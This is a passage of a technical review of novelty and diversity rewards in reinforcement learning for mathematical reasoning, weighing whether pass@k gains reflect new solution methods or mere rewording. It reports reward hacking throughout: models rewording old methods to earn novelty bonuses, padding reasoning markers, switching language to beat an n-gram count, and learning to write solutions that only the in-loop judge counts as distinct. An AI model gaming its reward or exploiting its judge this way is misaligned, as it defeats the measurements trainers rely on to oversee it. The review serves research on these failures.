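A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If ten of the AIME24 problems were this hard for the model, two tests of the same model would typically differ by about two problems, or 7 percentage points. A gain of 20 points is well above that, but results also vary between training runs, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

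Zhou and colleagues did six training runs on MATH-500 with variants of their novelty reward, which is close to repeating the same run. Five used different weightings of average and highest similarity, from only one to only the other, and the sixth replaced their embedding model with one from OpenAI. Pass@16 on AIME24 was between 39.7% and 43.2% in these runs, compared with 27.0% without novelty. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one lucky run with novelty, although all six are compared with a single run without it.

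The same paper gives a rough idea of the measurement noise. It reports how often the model finds at least one correct answer on problems where the majority answer is wrong. Before training, this figure was 46.6% in one run and 50.1% in the other, though both started from the same model. By step 180 it had fallen to 34.4% with TTRL but was 50.9% with EVOL-RL, a gap of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 at the start.

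The result on OlymMATH-Hard is less certain. Of the 100 problems, both trained models solved 20, only the model with the bonus solved 16, only the model without it solved 9, and neither solved the other 55. If the bonus made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time.

The model also barely solved the 16 extra problems, getting 24 of 512 attempts right. Each problem had at least one correct attempt, so at least eight had exactly one in 32. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 32 goes unsolved in 36% of sets of 32 attempts, so a second test could produce quite a different list of solved problems. Both pass@32 figures also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to overstate them.

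The bonus mostly helped on the other benchmarks too, but the effects were small. It raised pass@32 from 75.4% to 76.7% on AIME25 and from 56% to 60% on a set of problems that combine two areas of mathematics. On the easier OlymMATH set, it lowered pass@32 from 73.0% to 71.0%.

### Larger models and other tasks

The largest model in these studies, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, has 35 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues trained it on AIME24 for only 30 steps. With EVOL-RL, pass@16 was 88.4% on AIME24 and 71.4% on AIME25, compared with 86.2% and 67.9% with TTRL. The differences amount to about two thirds of a problem on AIME24 and one problem on AIME25.

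Thirty steps may have been too few for a fair test. In one of the 4-billion-parameter experiments, TTRL and EVOL-RL were still nearly indistinguishable at step 40. In the 35-billion-parameter run, TTRL had not yet reduced coverage, and its pass@16 on AIME24 was 5.4 points higher than before training. The experiment shows that EVOL-RL runs at this size without obvious harm, but provides little evidence about whether it prevents a collapse.

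There is better evidence that the gains aren't specific to one family of models. On OctoThinker-8B, which has a different architecture, pass@16 on AIME24 was 30.3% with EVOL-RL and 10.8% with TTRL, while pass@1 on MATH-500 was about the same. This compares the whole method with majority voting alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty reward.

The method also helps when the trainer has an answer key. Zhou and colleagues added novelty, the entropy bonus and the looser limit to GRPO and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH. Compared with GRPO alone, this raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME24 and 9.0 on AIME25, and pass@1 by 8.5 and 7.1. This matters in practice because most reinforcement learning on mathematics checks answers. Again, the comparison measures the combined effect of all three additions.

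Some benefits carry over to tests in other subjects. After label-free training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored a pass@4 of 78.5% with EVOL-RL and 73.9% with TTRL on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects. On BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, pass@4 was 24.9% with EVOL-RL and 24.1% with TTRL, but pass@1 was slightly lower with EVOL-RL.

These tests show transfer from mathematics rather than the effect of training on another kind of task with a novelty reward. Apart from the logic puzzles, all the training in these three studies was on mathematics. Programming would be a natural next step, since two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently.

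The closest evidence from programming concerns the opposite kind of reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for confidence in its own output instead of for passing tests. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and average output length shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. Training a model to favour outputs it already gives high probability can therefore do damage in programming too, but this doesn't show that rewarding novelty would help.

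### What it costs

Based on its measured time per step, the embedding reward in *ExTra* would add about 14 hours to a full run of 250 steps. Continuing from partial solutions would add nearly 9 more hours. The n-gram reward would take less than 3 hours.

*ExTra* generated 136,000 prompt instances, about 6% more than GRPO's 128,000 and far fewer than DAPO's 392,000. But the paper compares the methods by number of prompts, not by time. GRPO could also use an extra 23 hours to train for longer or draw larger groups, and a comparison at equal time would show whether novelty rewards are a better use of that time.

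Other methods added less computing time. Zhou and colleagues report that computing novelty took about 100 seconds per step, a small part of the total. The frozen-reference bonus should add even less, because the training algorithm already uses the same frozen copy to keep the model from drifting too far. Maniparambil and colleagues report that runs took about 70 hours on eight GPUs both with and without the bonus.

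### Does a higher pass@k mean new methods?

In the usual estimate of pass@k, which Duan and Thomson (2026), in *ROAM-GRPO*, write out, a problem with c correct completions out of n gets

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k completions from n. With 32 completions and k = 16, a problem with one correct completion scores 0.50 and a problem with two scores 0.76. It makes no difference whether the two use the same method.

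Pass@k can rise a lot when a model gets only modestly better at using one solution method. If the model's success rate on a hard problem goes from 5% to 10% because it makes fewer algebra mistakes while using the same method, its pass@16 on that problem goes from 56% to 81%. Pass@16 rises more than pass@1 in most of these experiments, but that alone doesn't show that the model has learned to solve problems in more ways.

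Results are more informative when pass@1 hardly changes. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, on which the model had trained without answers, adding a novelty reward raised pass@1 from 79.3% to 79.8% and pass@16 from 88.7% to 93.8%. The model got about the same number of completions right, but they covered about 25 more problems. This is good evidence that novelty rewards counteract narrowing, but it doesn't show whether the model uses several methods on any one problem.

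On multiple-choice tests, a higher pass@k may not reflect reasoning. GPQA, the science benchmark in the five-benchmark averages, has four options per question, so random guessing would get a pass@16 of 99%, higher than EVOL-RL's 89.1% after training on MATH-500. A model can raise its score just by spreading its answers more evenly over the options.

Longer reasoning is another possible explanation for the gains. In one experiment, EVOL-RL's completions more than tripled in length while TTRL's shrank slightly, so that by step 105 EVOL-RL's were about four times as long. A model that writes more has more room to check its work, even if it always uses the same method.

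More varied completions can also come with lower coverage. In *ExTra*, DAPO's completions were more varied than GRPO's on all three diversity measures, but its average pass@16 was lower (63.6% against 66.4%). Duan and Thomson trained a 2-billion-parameter model on alternative solutions that a judge had accepted as different. The model used more methods per problem than one trained with GRPO, but its peak pass@16 on MATH was slightly lower (89.8% against 91.0%) and its pass@1 was much lower.

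Maniparambil and colleagues attribute their own gain to the model's ability to change course rather than to new mathematical techniques. One of their examples asks for the angle between two lines in a regular tetrahedron. In 14 of 32 attempts, the model without the bonus calculated the obtuse angle between two vectors and gave that as its answer. The model with the bonus used the same coordinates and dot product. It then checked the result several times and, in one attempt, gave the conventional answer, the acute angle, so the problem counts as newly solved.

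Even changing approach accounts for only some of the successes. Of the 24 correct completions on the 16 extra problems, 3 contained a sequence in which the model tentatively proposed a hypothesis and then retreated from it, which the paper treats as a sign of recovery. Such sequences were rarer in failed attempts, appearing in 8 of 488.

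## Do high novelty scores mean different reasoning or different wording?

A novelty score rises when a completion uses a new method or explains a familiar one in new words. Rewording is usually easier, so a model may learn to do that instead of finding new methods. In the most direct test, which counted methods after training, models trained with novelty rewards used no more methods than models trained with ordinary GRPO. Other tests suggest that embeddings separate methods fairly well, at least on text that wasn't written by a model trained with novelty rewards.

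### When rewording pays

Suppose a correct completion earns 1 plus its novelty score, and a wrong one earns 0. On a given problem, algebra gives a model the right answer 80% of the time, and rewording the algebra earns a novelty bonus of 0.2. Geometry would earn a bonus of 0.4 but gives the right answer only 60% of the time. The average reward per attempt is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 for reworded algebra and 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 for geometry. Rewording therefore has the higher average reward, even though the novelty score correctly ranks geometry as more novel.

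Training also has more chances to reinforce rewording than new methods. GRPO can only reward what appears in the sampled group, and random sampling produces differences in wording in every group, but most groups don't include a rare method. A habit such as switching between terse and wordy explanations also works on any problem, while geometry helps with only some.

On some problems, the model may be able to use only one method. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three distinct methods that Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, could carry out. Only 33% of the problems in the MATH training set and 0.7% of those in GSM8K passed their filter, compared with 49% in the harder OlympiadBench. A problem that fails the filter may still have two methods, and the filter also removes problems with very short solutions or low success rates. But when a model can use only one method,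 a novelty reward can only favor differences in how it writes or carries out that method.

The kind of rewording that raises a novelty score depends on the reference set. If the trainer compares completions for the same prompt with each other, a new phrasing that they all share doesn't raise the score, so the model has to vary its phrasing from one completion to the next. If the trainer compares each completion with an archive of earlier ones, a gradual drift in style is enough to raise it.

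### Why the difference matters

Training on different methods can help a model in ways that training on different wordings doesn't. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write two sets of training examples, each with three solutions per problem. The solutions used three different methods in one set and the same method in three formats in the other. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B to imitate each set.

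On OlympiadBench, the copy trained on different methods got 67.6% of its solutions right, compared with 55.5% for the copy trained on different formats. The first copy got at least one of its three solutions right on 69.8% of problems, and the second did so on 65.8%. On AIME, the first copy had slightly higher average accuracy but solved one fewer of the 60 problems. Both copies were trained by imitation, so these results show the value of having several methods, but not whether a novelty reward can produce them.

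Using different methods also helps when a program combines several completions into one answer. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 solutions per problem by a single method, a majority vote was right 65.2% of the time. When the 16 solutions were spread over four methods, the vote was right 71.6% of the time. A stronger model supplied the methods.

### Comparing the measures with human judgement

To test whether the usual measures detect differences in method, Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 MATH problems. For each problem, they picked two pairs that seemed to share a method and two that didn't. Two graduate students from a pool of 17 then judged each pair without seeing those initial labels.

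The two people agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with about half if they had guessed. They agreed on 91% of algebra pairs but only 67% of pairs in geometry and in counting and probability. Even people with technical training often disagree about what counts as a different method, which limits how accurate any automatic measure can appear.

Bigram distance and cosine distance both placed some solutions that used the same method far apart and some that used different methods close together. Both did worse on problems whose solutions shared more words, where less of the text is specific to the method.

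To measure the effect of rewording directly, Lee and colleagues next generated three rewrites of each original solution that changed only local wording or notation, and three that also changed the format, for example from compact to wordy. With the lighter rewrites alone, pairs with the same method were further apart than the original pairs with different methods. Changing the format as well added little to the distance.

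This comparison deliberately rewrites only the pairs with the same method. Rewriting the other pairs too might have moved them further apart and restored the ranking. But leaving them unchanged matches the choice a model faces in training, where it can reword an old method or write out a new one in its usual style.

### Telling two methods from three

A useful measure should also rise when a varied set of solutions becomes more varied. Lee and colleagues compared pairs of sets, each with four correct solutions, where one set contained one more method than the other. They checked how often each measure scored the set with more methods higher. The solutions came from three models, including two with 32 billion parameters.

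All five measures tested did well at telling a set with one method from a set with two. They did much worse at telling two methods from three, or three from four. Four other embedding models showed the same pattern, as did the harder problems from OlympiadBench.

Part of this drop is built into the test. Suppose a perfect measure gives a distance of 0 to solutions with the same method and 1 to solutions with different methods. The average distance over the six pairs in each set would be:

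| Number of methods | Set with fewer | Set with more | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 3 against 4 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The gap is four times smaller in the two harder comparisons, so the same amount of noise from wording would cause many more errors. The measures may therefore still be sensitive to method once a set is varied, but the result shows that their signal is too weak to detect one extra method reliably. A novelty reward needs to do this to keep a model exploring.

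Testing single pairs avoids this problem. In these tests, cosine distance was the weakest of three measures for all three models, and bigram distance was the strongest for two. Reasoning Path Divergence, which has a language model summarise the steps before comparing them, was no better than counting bigrams. *ExTra*'s better results with embeddings are therefore weaker evidence that embeddings capture reasoning.

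### Counting methods after training

DQO and DIVER both reward variety among completions of the same prompt. DQO uses the log-determinant of a matrix of embedding similarities, while DIVER gives correct completions a bonus based on either BLEU or distinct equations.

Lee and colleagues used each training method to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH for 100 steps. They then drew 64 completions for each of 150 problems that have several known solution methods, and had GPT-5.2 group the correct completions by solution method. Cov@16 is the expected number of solution methods among 16 correct completions. Pass@32 comes from a separate test on OlympiadBench.

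| Training | Cov@16, 3B | Pass@32, 3B | Cov@16, 7B | Pass@32, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 60.3% | 1.956 | 66.5% |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 64.4% | 1.761 | 71.7% |
| DQO | 1.853 | 63.9% | 1.508 | 66.2% |
| DIVER, word sequences | 1.519 | 65.9% | 1.524 | 72.2% |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 66.7% | 1.573 | 71.1% |

Every trained model used fewer methods than the model it started from. On the 3B model, DQO and the equation version of DIVER used slightly more methods than GRPO, while the word-sequence version of DIVER used far fewer. On the 7B model, all three used fewer methods than GRPO. Pass@32 often rose even as the number of methods fell.

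Repeating the 3B runs shows that the small differences between training methods aren't reliable. The middle column below gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs. The last column gives the results for the original runs when Claude Sonnet 5 groups the solutions instead of GPT-5.2.

| Training, 3B model | Original run | Three runs | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | | 2.129 |
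| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.791 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.766 |
| DIVER, word sequences | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.756 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 1.712 |

The fall from the starting model is clear with either judge. The differences from GRPO are within the variation between runs, and the word-sequence version's large deficit almost disappears when Claude is the judge. At 3B, then, these novelty rewards neither preserved more methods than GRPO nor clearly destroyed more. The 7B deficits of 0.19 to 0.25 are two to three times the standard deviation of GRPO's 3B runs, but Lee and colleagues report only one 7B run of each training method.

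Longer training didn't help. After 200 steps, the 3B model's coverage was 1.450 with GRPO, 1.587 with DQO and 1.453 with the word-sequence version of DIVER. DQO kept the most methods, but its pass@1 was 25.9%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO.

These figures depend on how well the judges recognise methods. GPT-5.2 matched the final human label on 85% of the 80 pairs, and on 62 of the 64 where both people had agreed. On the 16 disputed pairs, it matched the authors' ruling only six times. Coverage therefore probably reflects clear changes of method better than borderline ones.

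The 150 problems also leave out the hardest cases, because Lee and colleagues kept only problems on which every 3B model, including the untrained one, got at least 16 of 64 completions right. A novelty reward might have more effect on problems that the model rarely solves, where a different method could lead to a correct answer.

### Where DIVER's extra variety came from

DIVER did increase the variety that it measured. Between steps 25 and 100, the average BLEU-based distance between completions rose, even though the model was using fewer methods than at the start. Lee and colleagues split this average into two parts:

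average distance = share of pairs with the same method × their average distance + share of pairs with different methods × their average distance

They found that 80.6% of the increase came from greater distances between completions that used the same method. Most of the added variety was therefore in how the model wrote or carried out a method, rather than in which method it chose.

Pairs with the same method could account for 80.6% of the growth in distance even if DIVER affected them no more strongly than other pairs. If four fifths of all pairs share a method and every distance grows by the same amount, those pairs account for 80% of the growth. When a model's Cov@16 is near 1.5, a large majority of its pairs probably share a method.

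The results for equations avoid this problem because Lee and colleagues held the number of methods fixed. They compared sets of four solutions that all used one method with sets of two solutions from each of two methods. The share of distinct equations rose sharply in the one-method sets but stayed fairly stable in the two-method sets. The model had learned to write a single method with more varied equations, and the score rewarded this.

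### Evidence that embeddings track reasoning

Zhou and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the embeddings that EVOL-RL uses to score novelty. To test the objection about rewording, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 300 solutions to 30 AIME problems, with instructions to preserve every reasoning step while polishing the language and notation.

The rewritten solutions had an average similarity of 0.834 to their originals, compared with 0.681 for separately written solutions to the same problem.

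They also used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge whether pairs of completions from 60 AIME problems shared an approach. For each problem, they sampled pairs from the most similar third and the least similar third by embedding similarity. The model classified 77.2% of the similar pairs as sharing an approach, but only 9.4% of the dissimilar pairs, so its judgments matched the embeddings for 83.9% of pairs overall. If novelty mostly reflected wording, many of the dissimilar pairs should have shared an approach.

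Agreement rose with completion length, from 75.0% on problems with completions under 3,000 tokens to 92.2% on those with completions over 6,000. Long completions may contain more evidence of the method for the embedding to capture, which would be encouraging for using novelty rewards with models that reason at length.

The most direct evidence comes from a model trained on the 30 problems of AIME24. A second judge, Qwen3-235B, compared pairs of correct solutions and found different approaches in 11.1% of pairs before training and 22.2% after. Coverage fell below its starting level in every model that Lee and colleagues trained, so a rise would be an important exception.

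The samples are small, though, with 25 pairs before training and 51 after, and Zhou and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. The reported percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs. Three out of 25 is 12.0%, and 11 out of 51 is 21.6%, so the rates may come from a different set of pairs. If the counts were 3 and 11, and the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this unlikely about 37% of the time.

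The rise may also have other causes. EVOL-RL includes an entropy bonus and a looser limit on rising token probabilities, and this test has no comparison model trained without the novelty reward. The trained model solved more problems, and the newly solved ones may allow more approaches.

### Why the findings differ

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-4B. These models belong to the same family, so the choice of embedding model probably isn't the main reason. The two groups differed more in what they compared.

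Zhou and colleagues measured the distance between a solution and another model's rewrite of it. Lee and colleagues started with two separately written solutions that shared a method, so the pair already differed in phrasing and detail before any rewriting. A rewrite can stay close to its original and still leave such a pair further apart than two solutions that use different methods.

The 0.681 figure covers other solutions to the same problem, many of which may share a method, so it doesn't measure the similarity between different methods either. Even among solutions produced after training, Qwen3-235B classified nearly four fifths of the correct pairs it compared as using the same approach. The rewriting test shows that a rewrite resembles its original more than another solution does, but it doesn't compare rewording with a change of method.

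The judge test includes wrong answers, which may make the task easier. The model it used averaged less than 20% accuracy on AIME, so more than four in five randomly chosen pairs would include at least one wrong completion. A solution that goes wrong early can look very different from a correct one without offering another way to solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which eight completions split into groups that match their final answers, but this doesn't show whether embeddings can separate two correct methods.

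Leaving out the middle third of pairs also raises the agreement. If embeddings sorted the omitted pairs no better than chance, agreement over all pairs would be about 73% instead of 83.9%. During training, every completion needs a score, including those with middling similarity.

Embeddings may work better on the AIME problems Zhou and colleagues used than in the tests on MATH. AIME problems are harder and the completions are longer, and Zhou and colleagues found the best agreement between the embeddings and their judge on longer completions. But they have no human labels to support the judge's verdicts, so part of the agreement could come from the judge and the embedding model responding to the same surface features.

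The most important difference is probably that DeepSeek-V3.2 was polishing the solutions, with no incentive to make them look dissimilar. A model in training gets a higher reward whenever its wording lowers the similarity, and it gets thousands of attempts. In the red-teaming experiments by Beutel and colleagues, outputs trained for novelty looked fairly uniform to people despite seemingly high diversity scores. So a measure that is accurate on ordinary text can still reward the wrong thing once a model has trained against it.

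### What a pure rewrite would earn

The rewriting test also gives a rough estimate of the bonus. If novelty is 1 minus similarity, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.834 gets a bonus of 0.166, while an unrelated solution with a similarity of 0.681 gets 0.319. Rewording a solution without changing its reasoning steps therefore gets about half the bonus of an unrelated solution.

Suppose a correct completion earns 1 plus this bonus, and a wrong one earns 0. A new approach with a bonus of 0.319 then has a higher expected reward than a reworded old solution with a bonus of 0.166 only if its success rate is more than 1.166/1.319, or about 88%, of the old method's. If rewording earned no bonus, 76% would be enough. The bonus for rewording therefore makes the model less likely to benefit from trying a less reliable method.

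EVOL-RL makes the result depend on what else is in the group, because it rescales novelty so that the most novel majority completion always gets the full bonus. Suppose most completions are near-copies with a novelty of 0.05, one is a rewrite at 0.166, and one may use a new approach at 0.319. The rewards for these majority completions would be:

| Group | Near-copy | Rewrite | New approach |
|---|---|---|---|
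| Without a new approach | 0.50 | 1.00 | |
| With a new approach | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

When no completion in the group uses a new approach, one that only rewords the usual approach gets the reward a new approach would have got. This is most likely once the model has settled on one method, which is when the novelty reward should favour a different one. EVOL-RL treats majority and minority answers separately, but this doesn't help because the reworded completion and the near-copies all have the same answer.

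These figures measure novelty as the distance from a single text, whereas EVOL-RL combines the average similarity with the highest. They also apply only if the model's rewording lowers similarity no more than DeepSeek-V3.2's did, which wasn't aimed at lowering it. If training produces rewrites with a similarity below 0.834, rewording would bring a larger novelty reward than these figures show.

### Counting changes of direction within a completion

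Another way to encourage varied reasoning is to reward a completion for changing direction partway through. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first taught models to insert one marker wherever their reasoning changes direction and another wherever they propose an answer. Their training method, DiScO, then counts the markers:

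| What the trainer counts | Reward for each | Maximum counted | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of direction | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Candidate answers | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Different candidate answers | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Correct candidate answers | 0.3 | 15 | 4.5 |

A correct final answer adds 2.0, so the diversity reward can be up to 5.5 times as large as the reward for correctness. Because the formula doesn't require a correct answer for the diversity reward, a wrong solution can score higher than a correct one. A direct solution that proposes the correct answer once earns 2.6, not counting a small reward for formatting, while a wrong solution with ten changes of direction and six different wrong candidates earns 2.8.

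As printed, the formula rewards padding, which means adding markers without adding reasoning. The model gains 0.4 each time it restates a correct candidate, because the restatement counts as both a candidate and a correct one. Nine restatements would add 3.6, more than the reward for the final answer. The caps limit the total gain, but the model can still gain a lot by padding.

In one of several checks for padding, Liang and colleagues had two people review the markers in 100 completions from the trained 7-billion-parameter model. The reviewers judged that 83% marked a real change in reasoning. The other 17% included repeated calculations and restated conclusions. The reviewers' agreement score was only 0.56 before they discussed their differences. The check also doesn't show whether the reward made padding more common, because there is no matching figure from before reinforcement learning.

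They also compared embeddings of the text before and after each marker with embeddings at random positions. They report a larger distance at the markers, but the values they give are 0.58 at the markers and 0.72 at random positions, which would mean the opposite. The numbers may be in the wrong order, or they may be similarities instead of distances, so this result can't support either conclusion until that is clear.

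More reassuringly, DiScO's completions were only 7% to 14% longer than the starting model's, so the model wasn't padding them with empty changes of direction. DiScO averaged 80.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for a model given the same preparation and then trained with GRPO without the diversity reward. Part of that gain may come from a technique that restarts stalled completions at test time, since DiScO averaged 78.3% without it.

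Liang and colleagues used the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, from step 50 of 112, so their results don't show whether padding increased later. The reward also doesn't compare completions with each other. A model could try algebra, switch to geometry and return to algebra the same way every time and still earn the full bonus for changing direction.

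## Can a judge that looks for different methods prevent rewording?

If a judge model compares methods and ignores wording, rewording an old solution should no longer earn a novelty reward. But the judge makes mistakes, and a model in training can learn to write solutions that exploit them. Lee and colleagues trained a model with this kind of reward and used a second judge to count the methods in its solutions. It used fewer methods than a model trained with plain GRPO. Two other studies report better pass@k from similar rewards, but neither compares the number of methods with that of a GRPO-trained model.

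### From groups to rewards

For each problem, the judge sorts the correct completions into groups by method. Each completion gets a bonus that depends on n, the number of completions in its group.

Suppose all six completions for a problem are correct, five by algebra and one by geometry.

| Formula | Each algebra solution | The geometric solution | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.20 | 1 | 2.00 |
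| 1/√n | 0.45 | 1 | 3.24 |

With 1/n, the rewards for each method add up to 1, so the total for the whole set is the number of methods. With 1/√n, the total also depends on how evenly the model uses the methods. It would rise from 3.24 to 3.46 if three solutions used each method.

When the model rewords one of the five algebra solutions, its bonus depends on how the judge classifies it. If the judge correctly groups it with the other four, the bonus stays at 0.20 under the first formula. If the judge wrongly classifies it as a new method, the bonus rises to 1, the same as the geometric solution's.

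Even a small error rate matters when new methods are rare. Suppose the judge wrongly puts 5% of ordinary algebra solutions in groups of their own. If geometry accounts for 5% of correct completions, about half of the solutions that look rare are really algebra. If geometry's share falls to 1%, that rises to about 83%. The judge is therefore least reliable at identifying rare methods when the model relies most heavily on one method. Training makes this worse if a particular phrasing causes the error, because the bonus makes that phrasing more common.

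### Weighting the advantage by rarity

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, apply the idea to GRPO's advantage:

new advantage = GRPO advantage / n^α

The constant α ranges from 0 to 1, and α = 0 gives plain GRPO. In a group with three correct algebra solutions, one correct geometric solution and two failures, GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of +0.71. If the failures used other methods, setting α = 1 leaves the geometric solution at +0.71 and lowers each algebra solution to +0.24.

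Because the judge groups wrong completions along with correct ones, the formula penalises failures that use unusual methods more than failures that use common ones. If both failures also used algebra, the algebra group has five members, and each failure gets −0.28 instead of −1.41. A failure that used an unusual method and was alone in its group would keep the full −1.41.

When every completion for a problem is correct, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and dividing them changes nothing. The model can't gain from rewording on these problems, but the formula doesn't help preserve rare methods on them either.

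Hu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, sampling eight completions per problem. The judge was a larger model from the same family, with 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5-7B and 32 billion for the other two. They summarise the results as the average pass@k over all k from 1 to K. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Test | Untrained, K = 64 | GRPO, K = 64 | Rarity weighting, K = 64 | Untrained, K = 256 | GRPO, K = 256 | Rarity weighting, K = 256 |
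|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13.1 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 33.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 11.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 29.1 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| Physics olympiad problems | 21.2 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 32.2 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Medical cases | 55.5 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 69.0 |

Rarity weighting beats GRPO in every row, though by less than half a point on the medical cases. On Qwen3-8B it also beats two other methods for keeping a model exploring, but one lead is only 0.4 points, on 236 physics problems. The tables give single values with no measure of variation between runs.

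Pass@k doesn't measure how many different methods a model finds, so Hu and colleagues also compared the model's solutions with human ones. For 20 AIME problems, they collected published solutions, usually three to five per problem, and merged those that shared a core idea. They checked which of these methods appeared among each model's correct completions in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the untrained model found two.

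This is encouraging because people, rather than the training judge, identified the methods. But the comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether rarity weighting did better than GRPO. Even if training made no difference, the same model would come out ahead on all four problems that changed 12.5% of the time.

Higher accuracy can also raise this measure, because a model that solves a problem more often has more correct completions to match with human methods. Suppose a method accounts for 10% of a model's correct completions. If the model is right 10% of the time, the method has a 28% chance of appearing in 32 attempts. At 30% accuracy, the chance rises to 62%, even though the model's mix of methods hasn't changed. Cov@16 avoids this problem by always drawing 16 correct completions.

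### Training a classifier to recognise equivalent solutions

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small trained classifier instead of a large judge to decide whether two completions are equivalent. Its method, Darling, measures a completion's diversity as the share of other completions for the same prompt that the classifier labels as different from it, then multiplies the task reward by this share.

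In the group with five algebra solutions and one geometric one, each algebra solution differs from one of its five siblings and gets 0.2. The geometric solution differs from all five and gets 1. A wrong completion gets 0 however unusual it is. But as printed, the formula also gives 0 to every completion when the whole group uses one method, so the reward doesn't distinguish correct completions from wrong ones in such a group.

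Like Dr. GRPO, Darling leaves out the division by the standard deviation. On open-ended prompts, this raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49.

For those prompts, the classifier learned from human judgements of whether two answers were equivalent. Its labels matched human judgements on 78% of held-out pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after Darling. Darling also scored higher than GRPO on quality.

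The count of distinct answers comes from a different classifier than the reward does, but both classifiers learned from the same human judgements, so they may make similar mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, it names three different shops in four answers, which is an improvement, but two of the answers recommend the same shop for different reasons. Li and colleagues describe those two as meaningfully distinct, though a user who wanted four suggestions might disagree.

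The mathematics classifier learned from verdicts by Llama-3.3-70B rather than by people. It matched them on 89% of 200 held-out examples, but this measures agreement with Llama, not accuracy in recognising methods. Llama's instructions were also looser than those Lee and colleagues gave their judge. Llama was told to count two solutions as different even if they shared a general approach, as long as they differed meaningfully in important intermediate steps. Darling can therefore reward a new way of carrying out the same method.

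On four mathematics competitions, Darling beat GRPO on both accuracy and pass@128:

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward for new four-word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, Darling | 26.9% | 61.0% |

On Qwen3-14B, the gains over GRPO were 1.9 points on pass@1 and 10.2 on pass@128. The middle row gives the results when a count of word sequences replaced the classifier. The model often exploited that count by switching to another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. The classifier worked better than counting words. But Li and colleagues measure diversity in mathematics by pass@k, so their results don't show whether the model used more methods.

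### When the model trains against the judge

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, as the in-loop judge while training Qwen2.5-3B on MATH. They replaced DIVER's measure of difference with one of three formulas and kept the rest of DIVER unchanged. The formulas were 1/n, 1/√n and a smoothed version, √(3/(n + 2)), which gives 0.65 for a group of five. GPT-5.2 was the held-out judge.

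| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Cov@16, held-out judge | Cov@16, in-loop judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| 1/√n | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| 1/n | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.492 | 1.708 |

By the held-out judge's count, all three formulas left the model with fewer methods than GRPO did. With the 1/√n reward, coverage fell 38% from its starting level by that count, but only 18% by the in-loop judge's.

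The main evidence of exploitation is a reversal in which judge counted more methods. GPT-5.2 counted more than Qwen for the untrained model and the one trained with GRPO, but Qwen counted more for all three models trained on its verdicts. With 1/√n, the order reversed within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only Qwen, the in-loop judge, counted as different.

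The model didn't become very good at fooling its judge, though. If it had, the in-loop judge's count of methods should have risen well above GRPO's. By that count, the 1/√n model used slightly fewer methods than the GRPO model, and the best of the three formulas led GRPO by only 0.084.

Part of the loss may also come from extra updates on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attributed narrowing to repeated updates of this kind. When every completion for a problem is correct, GRPO normally makes no update. DIVER adds its bonus before GRPO normalises the rewards, so these completions produce a full-size update whenever the judge sorts them into groups of different sizes. The bonus is meant to steer these updates towards rare methods, but when the judge is wrong, it steers them towards a particular wording.

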